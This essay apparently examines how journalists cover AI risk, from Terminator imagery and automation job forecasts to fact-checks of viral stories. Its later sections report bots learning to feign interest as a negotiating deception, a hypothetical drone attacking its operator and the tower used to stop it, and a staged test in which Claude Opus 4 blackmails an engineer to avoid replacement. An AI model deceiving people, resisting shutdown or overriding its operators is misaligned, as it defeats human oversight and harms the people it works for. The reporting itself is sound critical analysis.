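When *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, several researchers told BBC News, in *Why Terminator*, what they disliked about the films. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said the films didn't match how engineers build AI systems. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, dismissed the idea of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, saying "that's not going to happen". Bengio thought people should worry more about how humans would abuse AI, for instance in surveillance and war. Joanna Bryson, of the University of Bath, wanted journalists to show AI developers' cubicles, because AI is "just a technology that people use to do things". The reporter agreed, then asked whether readers would have clicked on the story without its killer-robot photograph.

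Some of the reassurance in that article is now out of date. It described AI that could play board games and recognise faces but struggled to excel at more than one task, whereas a single model can now write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems. Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats loss of control as a serious possibility. He had also told the BBC that the best systems of 2019 could not control the body of a mouse. This was a fair answer to the film, where the danger is a machine with a body, but it had little bearing on the argument about software, which doesn't need one.

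The rest of the complaint is valid, because facial recognition was already helping the Chinese authorities track Uighurs in 2019, and reporters could cover that without bringing in a robot from the future.

Piper and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, dislike the comparison because they think the films make a real danger look ridiculous, whereas Grefenstette thought the films made an unrealistic danger look real. skluug quotes a 2018 interview in which Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article about the subject.

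skluug replies that advocates who want to sound respectable end up denying something they believe. A speaker who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious. Films can also help people take an unfamiliar danger seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord credits two films about asteroids, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with news of a comet hitting Jupiter, with helping to win political support for asteroid defence. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path, however, while nobody can do the same for an AI takeover, so a film is a riskier guide to AI.

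One of skluug's examples shows how denying a resemblance to science fiction can distort a story. Vox published an article by Dylan Matthews under a headline saying that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator* and would be "creepier". The article described two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant every kind of influence, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He didn't know whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's angle or resulted from it.

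The disagreement is partly about how much of a film a comparison implies. Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes Yisong Yue, a computing professor at Caltech, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says it would not happen as it does in the films. skluug does not defend the time travel or the evenly matched war, only the idea that a powerful machine might remove people who threaten its aims. Both positions are reasonable, and a reporter can respect both by stating which part of the film applies, since a photograph of a robot can't show that.

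### Hopes and fears in fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, worked with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on why such stories take the forms they do. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts. It gives three reasons why fictional AI so often has a human body. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own image. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need actors.

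Cave and Dihal pair each great hope for AI with a fear. AI might cure disease and ageing, but people who no longer fall ill or age could lose their humanity. If it frees people from work, it may also make them obsolete. Machines that satisfy every desire could leave people with no need for one another, and machines that protect people could turn on them. The last pair is the plot of *Terminator*. The other three are closer to a gradual handover, and they show that a cheerful story and a frightening one can describe the same future. Fiction favours the fears because happy futures are hard to write about when nothing goes wrong in them.

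One researcher analysed a large collection of subtitles and found that control was a recurring theme in films about AI. Control also mattered to members of the public who discussed AI with scientists. People may worry about control for the same reasons screenwriters do, so this overlap doesn't show that the films created the concern.

The Royal Society calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. This is the judgement of people at a workshop, several of them journalists, and the report gives no count to support it. In Japan the familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is friendly and helpful. The contrast shows that audiences don't have to imagine AI as an enemy, but it doesn't show whether the Japanese or the British picture is a better guide to the risk.

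The report warns that false fears could lead to bad regulation and distract from present problems such as biased decisions, and that false hopes could end in disillusionment. It also says fear can be useful, since some workshop participants thought early fears of nuclear power had helped make engineers careful. But deciding which fears are false requires a forecast. The report says many stories about AI concerned things "decades if not centuries away", but machines that converse fluently, which are common in those stories, reached the public four years after the report.

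The Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), called for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That may be a reasonable goal for an academy of sciences, but news reporters should not share it, because an accurate story about a technology that turns out to be dangerous will reduce confidence in it.

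### Three close readings of newspapers

Nerlich searched a news database in June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English and surveyed the roughly 200 from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. A handful of men dominate the coverage. The futurist Ray Kurzweil disappears after 2007, Rees and Bostrom become regular sources, Elon Musk joins them from 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, appears in 2023.

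Several of them compared AI to a bomb. Musk called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bostrom wrote that people facing an explosion of machine intelligence were like small children playing with a bomb. This comparison is more respectable than the Terminator, but it also has faults. A bomb has no goals, does nothing until someone sets it off, and then explodes all at once, so the comparison suits a story about misuse or sudden disaster better than one about a system that pursues the wrong aim.

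Readers of British newspapers could also find better explanations that didn't involve robots, though perhaps not often. Hawking said that the real risk was "competence", not malice, because a very capable AI would achieve its goals whether or not they matched people's own. In 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt pointed out that even quite stupid programs could be dangerous if enough of them ran at once, and compared them to Ebola, which causes havoc without thinking. Nerlich described Shadbolt as "a lone voice".

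Nerlich says her blog post only scratches the surface. Her search required the phrase "existential risk", so it was bound to find people who use that phrase and could not show how prominent they were in AI news as a whole.

Horváthová read far fewer articles, but more closely. Her search of British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's release found 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most of these mentioned existential risk only in passing. Computer counts can hide this, because a phrase search can count a passing remark the same as a two-page feature.

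She then analysed five articles in detail: the Daily Mail feature, a news report in The Independent, an opinion piece in The Guardian, an article in The Times by two Oxford professors and an analysis in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper. The articles contained little about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Typically, the writer quoted an influential person on the danger and moved on to another subject, such as regulation or the Scottish economy. Only the Guardian writer seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

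All the sources were men from rich Western countries. One of the few women mentioned was included because someone had misused her picture. Most of the people quoted came from computer science, the AI industry or government. Horváthová argues that this leaves out feminist and non-Western views, and with them questions about who controls AI and whom it already harms. A reporter could have put these questions to a labour lawyer or a sociologist. The story also lacked an explanation of how a catastrophe might happen. More varied sources would not have been enough to supply one, because the reporter also needed to press the experts already in the story.

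Readers can check these observations against the five articles, but so small a sample can't support the conclusion that British news media portray the risk in a sensational way. Horváthová chose the articles for their variety, so they can't show what was typical. At least three are comment or analysis rather than straight news. Two are not especially alarming. The Guardian writer called talk of extinction "silly", and the Oxford professors argued that people were still in control.

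The findings also depend on Horváthová's interpretation, and no second coder checked her readings. She states that she is left-wing and that she opposed the focus on distant dangers before she began. A reader who thought extinction likely might have cited the same lack of detail as evidence that the articles treated it too lightly. Horváthová also wrongly describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist and Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. These errors weaken her finding that all five articles mention people or institutions connected with effective altruism without naming the movement.

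Horváthová acknowledges that the articles seldom mention science fiction directly. She links them to it partly because stories of rebellious machines are much older than AI research. But the age of those stories doesn't show that the articles draw on them, since novelists also wrote about travel to the Moon long before engineers made it possible.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT but no simple enthusiasm. They repeatedly found "open-ended technological inevitability", the assumption that AI will certainly transform society, though nobody knows how. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over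 the outcome, and Magalhães and Smit describe the journalists as both narrators and actors.

This helps explain how one critic can see hype and another doom in the same newspaper. An article that promises a medical revolution and one that warns of disaster may both assume that the technology is coming. Counting benefits and harms would put them on opposite sides and miss this shared assumption. *Terminator 2* leaves more room for choice, since its heroes try to stop anyone from building Skynet.

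All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Governments have signed treaties on both, so neither comparison has to imply that people are helpless. Climate change is the closer match for a gradual handover, because it builds up over decades through the ordinary decisions of billions of people, whereas a few people could start a nuclear war within minutes.

Magalhães argues that journalists have served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The first claim is plausible, since a company gains if the public believes that nobody can refuse its product. The second depends on how much support such resistance has and how good its arguments are, and articles from three newspapers can't settle that. This kind of reading also can't distinguish a journalist's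 assumption from a correct prediction. By the end of 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, so a reporter who wrote in 2021 that it would be hard to avoid was right about that.

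## Predictions of lost jobs and of plenty, checked against events

Close reading can show that a reporter treats some future as certain, but judging whether the reporter was right requires comparing the prediction with later events. Predictions about work are well suited to this comparison because governments count jobs every month and some forecasts about machines and work are nearly a century old.

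### From Keynes to the automation scare

In October 1930, as the Great Depression deepened, the British magazine The Nation and Athenaeum published an essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes called "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". Keynes expected people in the richer countries to be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, and imagined them sharing the remaining work in a 15-hour week. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought this would be temporary.

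Later writers often cite Keynes's warning of technological unemployment without mentioning that he expected it to pass. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) does this when it introduces the study with his "frequently cited prediction of widespread technological unemployment."

So far Keynes looks right about plenty and wrong about leisure. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, estimate that US output per person has grown about 1.9% a year since 1870. At that rate, it would have grown about sixfold in the 96 years since the essay. But a full-time job in the United States is still around 40 hours a week.

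American reporters returned to the fear of lost jobs in the early 1960s. In February 1961, with the country in a recession and nearly 7% of the workforce unemployed, Time published "The Automation Jobless", in which experts worried that machines would keep the economy from creating enough new jobs. By 1966 unemployment had fallen below 4%, although companies had gone on automating. Time had good reason to report the worry, but high unemployment during a recession was poor evidence for it.

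Some less dramatic forecasts from those years were more accurate. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, recall that Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that computers would take over routine jobs. He gave no date for this, although he had given one for his failed forecast about chess. In case studies from the same year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that a little over 80% of the employees affected by new office computers did routine work such as filing and keeping records. Jobs of this kind declined after 1980.

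### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, which is the best-known number in coverage of automation. They started with 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each job involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks with enough data, and a 0 if it couldn't.

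Frey and Osborne then chose nine O\*NET ratings for things they thought machines did badly, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A program learned how the 70 labels varied with the nine ratings and gave every occupation a score, *f*. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) turned the score into a probability, so a score of 0 became 50% and 2 became 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. In 2010 those occupations employed 47% of the workers in the study, or about 65 million people.

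They tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This showed that the program could reproduce the experts' opinions, but not that those opinions were right. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) doubt that the experts were always right. For instance, the experts had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although part of the job is to interview staff and interpret how an organisation is doing.

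The 70% cut-off was also arbitrary. Coelli and Borland recalculated the total with slightly different employment figures. Changing only the cut-off, they got 64% at a cut-off of 50%, 48% at 70%, and 31% at 90%.

The estimate measured exposure, meaning what machines might be able to do. Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of the machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They later used farming to illustrate the difference between exposure and actual job losses. More than 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, so a similar estimate in 1900 could have been correct about farm work without implying that 40% of Americans would be unemployed.

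Frey and Osborne were less clear about timing. In their 2013 paper they wrote that the jobs could go "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. In 2018 they insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had given no timeline. It is fair to say that they did not predict the number of lost jobs. But their denial of a timeline is hard to reconcile with "perhaps a decade or two", and reporters who mentioned 20 years did not invent the figure.

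### What headline writers did with it

Reports of the finding almost immediately turned exposure to automation into job loss. MIT Technology Review's *Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization* (2013) had a careful headline, but the line beneath it said that 45% of occupations "will be automated within the next 20 years". The article explained that regulation and cheap labour would affect the pace. A week later, the researchers' own university also turned exposure into loss in the title of its summary, Oxford Martin School's *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (2013), although the first sentence described jobs that "could be susceptible".

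The pattern continued for years. The Christian Science Monitor's *If robots replace half of US workers, what role will humans play?* also said that new jobs would arise. Khaleej Times' *The AI revolution will change work. Nobody agrees how*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times article, recalls a headline saying that the rich and their robots were about to make "half the world's jobs disappear", though the estimate had covered only the United States. Even a sceptical columnist, in IndustryWeek's *Nine Years on, Predicted AI Job Loss Hasn't Happened* (2022), described the estimate as a forecast that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated", which made it easier to refute.

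Some outlets took more care. ZME Science's *Half of U.S. jobs at risk of being taken over by computers* stressed the limits of what the researchers claimed. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be* traced most of the alarming headlines to this one study and admitted that The Conversation had published some of them.

According to Coelli and Borland, researchers applied the same American probabilities to Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Africa and other countries, and the World Bank applied them to 40 developing countries. All the resulting percentages depended on the labels that one group in Oxford had given to 70 jobs, but each country got its own percentage and its own headlines, so a reader might have thought that many independent studies agreed. The "world without work" frame that Imbrie and colleagues tracked reached its largest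 share of AI coverage in the same period, in 2015.

### Counting tasks

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and a machine that does one of them may leave the rest. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He expected algorithms to read scans better than people within five or perhaps ten years. A New York Times article counts reading images as one of 30 tasks that radiologists do, and reports that by 2023 some in the field feared a shortage of radiologists. Hinton's deadline was for how well machines would read scans, which is a separate question from whether hospitals would still want radiologists.

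*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a 2016 paper led by the economist Melanie Arntz, used survey data on what individual workers do. It estimated that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries could be automated, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A later OECD study estimated 14%. LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* called an earlier OECD study with a lower estimate "predictably underreported". That claim is plausible, though the writer gives no count of articles.

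The lower estimates have problems too. Osborne and Frey point out that Arntz's team used workers' sex, education and income to predict how automatable their jobs were. A woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would then seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who does the same work. Coelli and Borland, who criticize the 47% estimate, also doubt the usual explanation for the 9% estimate. They think much of the gap between the two estimates arises because the survey grouped occupations into 39 broad categories.

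The OECD's 14% also depends on a cut-off. It covers jobs with a risk above 70%, and the OECD put another 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%. A cut-off of 50% would have made the headline number 46%. A reporter could therefore have taken either "half of jobs at risk" or "one job in seven at risk" from the same table, and readers would have learned very little from either without the cut-off.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

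Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 estimates with US employment up to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of a single cut-off, riskier occupations did grow significantly more slowly. But that link mostly disappeared once they allowed for how routine the work was, which economists already knew mattered. The 2013 study classed personal care aides as a high-risk occupation, but their number nearly doubled to more than two million.

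Events in those five years can't refute Frey and Osborne, because employers may not use a technology that is available, and the two decades from 2013 don't end until 2033. But they are evidence against the headlines about vanishing jobs. Perhaps for that reason, the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied had nearly stopped mentioning mass job losses by 2021–22.

Frey and Osborne's estimate of which jobs were exposed now looks more doubtful than their total. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers and rated most work in the arts, media, science and engineering as low-risk. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Frey and Osborne's forecast fits the weakness in customer service but not in graphic design.

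### A chief executive's forecast, 18 months later

On 28 May 2025 the news site Axios published *Behind the Curtain*, an interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios noted the irony that he had spent that day promoting products that could replace workers.

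The Axios reporters then went beyond what Amodei had said. They described business leaders replacing people "almost overnight" and claimed that few doubted the change was coming fast. They quoted Sam Altman, who runs another AI company, for the other side, but no labour economist. They listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as early signs. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would put some 10 million more out of work.

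Other outlets changed the forecast when they repeated it. Amodei had said that unemployment could spike to 10–20%, but The Post Millennial's *Anthropic CEO says AI could wipe out HALF of entry-level white-collar jobs* reported that it "will likely spike by 10-20 percent". Read literally, a rise of 10–20% would take unemployment from 4% to less than 5%. If the writer meant percentage points, it would reach 14–24%.

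Two days later, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that some companies were already backtracking. But in September, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) urged readers to listen to Amodei and to 20 chief executives, all of whom said they were scaling back their hiring plans. Executives know their own plans well, but they know much less about whether other employers will hire the people they turn away.

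Amodei's account has changed since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people may expand the other 10% and become far more productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A story that quoted only one of these statements would have misrepresented his views.

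The following month Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's model to automate had fared no worse than other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Anthropic has an interest in calming fears about its products, but his finding also contradicts its chief executive. McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a Stanford study from August 2026 that put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations about 19% below its expected level.

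### Why 4% unemployment does not settle it

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well below the 10% in Amodei's forecast, so the shortest version of that forecast, one year, has failed. The longest version runs until May 2030 and can't be judged yet. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists at the Anthropic Institute, modelled three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. Current figures are compatible with the early part of either path.

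The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell in November because the labour force shrank. The labour force had lost a million people in a year. If they had all stayed in it and been unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Many probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

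Even so, evidence should be able to count against a forecast. A forecaster who says something "could" happen "within five years" has made a weak commitment and can wait a long time before it is checked. Reporters can ask what should be visible by a given date if the forecaster is right, such as rising unemployment among junior lawyers or accountants compared with nurses. Lichtenberg used this kind of test, pointing out that if companies were replacing junior staff at the pace Amodei described, McCrory's data should already show it.

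A single month's figures are a poor test of any prediction. Rainey led with the loss of 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but also quoted an economist who called the same report "awesomely strong". Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) followed the official statisticians in calling payrolls essentially unchanged, which was the better description because the survey's margin of error is over 100,000 jobs.

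### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. Only about 1,200 of the layoffs attributed to AI came in October 2026. Wilkins reported that figure under a headline saying data was "now showing" signs of AI taking jobs, although Goldman also based its case on weak employment in industries exposed to AI.

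A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence because the company chooses it. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. A company that sells AI has a further motive, since blaming AI for layoffs advertises its product. Others may cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI caused the layoffs but didn't take over the workers' tasks. *高盛AI报告* (2026), from the Chinese finance site CFi.CN, reports that companies had recently begun to cite AI less often and market conditions more, though what was happening inside the companies may not have changed as quickly.

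The count can also be too low because it includes only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI. It misses firms that quietly stop replacing people who leave. To find out whether AI took over the work, a reporter could ask which tasks the software now does, whether output has fallen, and whether the company has hired contractors or rehired staff. Axios listed three employers but quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI.

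*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) set the 208,000 layoffs beside 319,000 additional construction jobs linked to data centres. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created a net 111,000 jobs, because the first figure is a total of layoffs over three and a half years, including people who have since found work, while the second is an estimate of how far current employment exceeds its usual trend. Many of the building jobs will end when the data centres are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

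Reports also differ on which workers are hurt most. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that it was workers aged 35 and older, whose job searches were about five weeks longer. Five weeks later, Faisal reported in a headline that young technology workers were suffering first. Both may be right, because older people can struggle to replace a lost job while younger ones struggle to get their first.

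Customer service, one of the fields where Goldman found weakness, is a closer test than the national totals because chatbots compete directly with its staff. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of slower growth through 2034 for customer support representatives. Slower growth fits the direction of the forecasts, but it is far from the disappearance of an occupation.

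### Cures and the end of work

In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that very capable AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He discussed what might slow this progress, including the time experiments take, scarce data and the rules for clinical trials. He was less confident that poor countries would share in the gains than that AI could invent the treatments.

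Little of that reasoning appeared in the Axios interview. Amodei described a future in which "cancer is cured", the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Axios called this "one very possible scenario" and spent several paragraphs on how the jobs might disappear but none on how cancer would be cured. It did not explain whether he meant every cancer, how long trials would take or who could afford the treatment. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years, whereas US output per person has historically taken about 37 years to double.

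Promises of free time need the same scrutiny. Wilkins cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. Wilkins takes this as a sign that AI adds to their work, but it may equally be that busy people are keener to try it. Either way, the finding is not yet evidence of a shorter working week.

### Extinction and abundance on one graph

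Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, drew both extremes on a chart in 2025. It shows US output per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by four possible lines to 2050. One continues the historical trend and another adds a modest boost from AI. A third shoots upwards as machines end scarcity, and the last drops to zero as they end humanity. (Strictly, output per person would be undefined if there were no people.)

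Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little evidence to give either extreme much weight. In their preferred case, growth would be 0.3 percentage points a year higher for a decade, leaving people about 3% better off than the trend. They called this "not trivial but not earth shattering either". But 0.3 was the lowest figure in a range from Goldman Sachs economists, which had a median of 1.5 and a top of 3.0. Ten years at the median would leave people about 16% better off, and ten years at the top about 34%. The chart had no line for either, so it showed nothing between the very cautious 0.3-point estimate and the end of scarcity.

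The picture spread widely. Moneywise reports that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared it and that a Deutsche Bank strategist built a client note around it. Thornhill opened *Who's right about AI*, in the Financial Times, with the joke that a central bank had modelled human extinction and found that GDP goes to zero, then gave the modest central forecast. Richey objected in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither extreme line came from a model or "even a spreadsheet". Wynne and Derr had labelled those lines hypothetical, and their article carried a notice that the views were theirs, not the Federal Reserve's. Anyone who shared only the picture left out the article's assessment of likelihood, so all four lines looked equally serious.

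### Who would own the gains, and who would decide

Output per person is an average. If ten people earn $50,000 each and one of them gains $500,000, the average doubles while the other nine gain nothing. Wynne and Derr's abundant future could therefore be one where everybody is rich or one where a few people own the machines, and their article doesn't discuss which. That future could also be the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people prosper while losing influence.

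Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that British wages stagnated for the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Other historians find that wages rose during that period, and all agree that workers eventually gained. A reader deciding whether to welcome automation might still want to know how long workers would have to wait for such gains.

Axios covered ownership better than most accounts of abundance did. It named the likely winners, including AI companies and their investors, and quoted Amodei's fear that people who no longer create economic value would lose their political leverage. It was more fatalistic about who would decide the outcome. It said market forces would keep driving AI forward, and Amodei compared the technology to a train that people could steer but not stop. In the New York Times article, by contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu said the outcome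 depended partly on whether companies chose to replace workers or to help them do more, though he wasn't optimistic about which they would choose.

Amodei also proposed that the government tax AI companies' revenue at perhaps 3% and distribute the money. Axios added that the tax could raise "trillions of dollars". To raise $1 trillion a year at that rate, the companies would need about $33 trillion in annual revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025.

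## Reports of machines out of control, checked against the record

Reports that a machine has escaped or attacked someone can usually be checked against a research paper, a chat log or security records. This makes them easier to check than forecasts about jobs, which can take decades. The five stories below all spread widely between 2017 and 2026.

Some of these reports described events that never happened. Others presented a staged test as spontaneous behaviour, attributed a human motive to a machine's output, or left out the conditions that had made a real event possible. People also made the opposite mistake of dismissing real findings as marketing or science fiction.

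### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

On 14 June 2017 Facebook published a blog post about chatbots that could bargain. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiments in full. Two programs had to divide a few objects between them, such as two books, a hat and three balls. Each object was worth different amounts to the two programs, and neither had access to the other's values. If they failed to agree within ten rounds, both scored zero.

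The programs first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised, earning rewards for good deals. Facebook explained that it let only one program keep learning during practice, because when both did, they drifted away from human language. The researcher Dhruv Batra compared the result to saying "the" five times to ask for five of something. Early experiments had not rewarded good English. Mike Lewis, another researcher, told Snopes that the team stopped those experiments and changed the method because it wanted bots that could talk to people. He said that there was no panic and that the project continued.

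The first reports were calm. The headline in the Philippines on 20 June was *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017). Sneha (2017) traced the later coverage in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*. On 14 July the website Co.Design quoted the researchers, printed a garbled exchange between two bots and asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. Over the following days Elon Musk warned American governors about AI and quarrelled publicly with Mark Zuckerberg about it. On 29 July Inquisitr combined the garbled exchange with a reference to Skynet. The story then spread from Inquisitr to Tech Times, then to an Indian news agency, and from there to large Indian news sites.

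By 1 August The Independent had reported that Facebook's robots were shut down after talking in their own language. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* described the bots as "defying codes provided", but they drifted from English because their code did not reward them for using it.

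Corrections came quickly. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July and added, in a post that Netimperative reprinted, that by the newspapers' standard every researcher "shuts down AI" whenever they stop a program. The BBC also debunked the story, as The Drum reported in *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). But an agency story in Business Standard quoted Batra's complaint and still repeated the shutdown claim.

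The headlines also left out a more interesting result. Without being programmed to do so, some of the bots had learned to feign interest in a worthless object so that they could later give it up as a concession. This was more relevant than the garbled English to whether AI might learn to deceive people. A careful report would have mentioned it and explained that the researchers changed the experiment because the bots' shorthand was useless for talking to people.

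### The drone that "killed" its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London in May 2023. Its published highlights, which Willison (2023) quoted, reported a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to the highlights, a drone in "one simulated test" had learned that destroying missile sites was its main aim, and it attacked its human operator because the operator could forbid a strike. In another part of the account, which Aviacionline quotes, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

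Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported this as a test that had taken place. A headline in DP Tribune said a military AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation, which at least made clear that no person had died. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out that the Skynet reference came from the society itself, which had titled the passage "Is Skynet here already?"

No such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its page, and Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces it, including the sentence "We've never run that experiment".

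Reporters had a better excuse here than in 2017, because a respected professional body had attributed the story to an officer who ran the relevant tests. But they were relying on one second-hand paragraph about an extraordinary event, and they could have asked the Air Force who ran the simulation, when, and whether there was a written report. If they got no answers, a careful reporter would have written that the society's summary described such a test and that the Air Force had not confirmed it.

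Despite the correction, Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. The imaginary drone attacks its operator because a person stands between it and its goal, and the factory system in the researchers' argument resists being switched off for the same reason. Hamilton's story illustrates a risk, but it isn't evidence of how any actual drone behaves.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its safety tests. For one test, the researchers invented a company and a set of emails. They told the model that it was an assistant at the company and gave it the emails, which revealed that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also asked the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term.

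Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Even when the emails said the replacement model shared its values, it threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in 84% of trials. When the researchers gave it more options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as sending pleas to the people in charge.

TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC wrote in its own that an AI system "resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Anyone who read only the headlines could have thought the model had threatened real engineers. Both articles explained that the company was fictional, and the BBC also mentioned that the model's choices were restricted, so their text needed no correction. A better headline would have included the words "in a staged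 test".

A staged test can still show something about a model, just as a crash test does about a car. Nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone. But the 84% rate comes from one scenario built to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. A month later, Anthropic reported that leading models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail in a similar scenario. The first stories had made Claude look unusually dangerous, partly because Anthropic had published its tests.

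### What Bing's chatbot "wanted"

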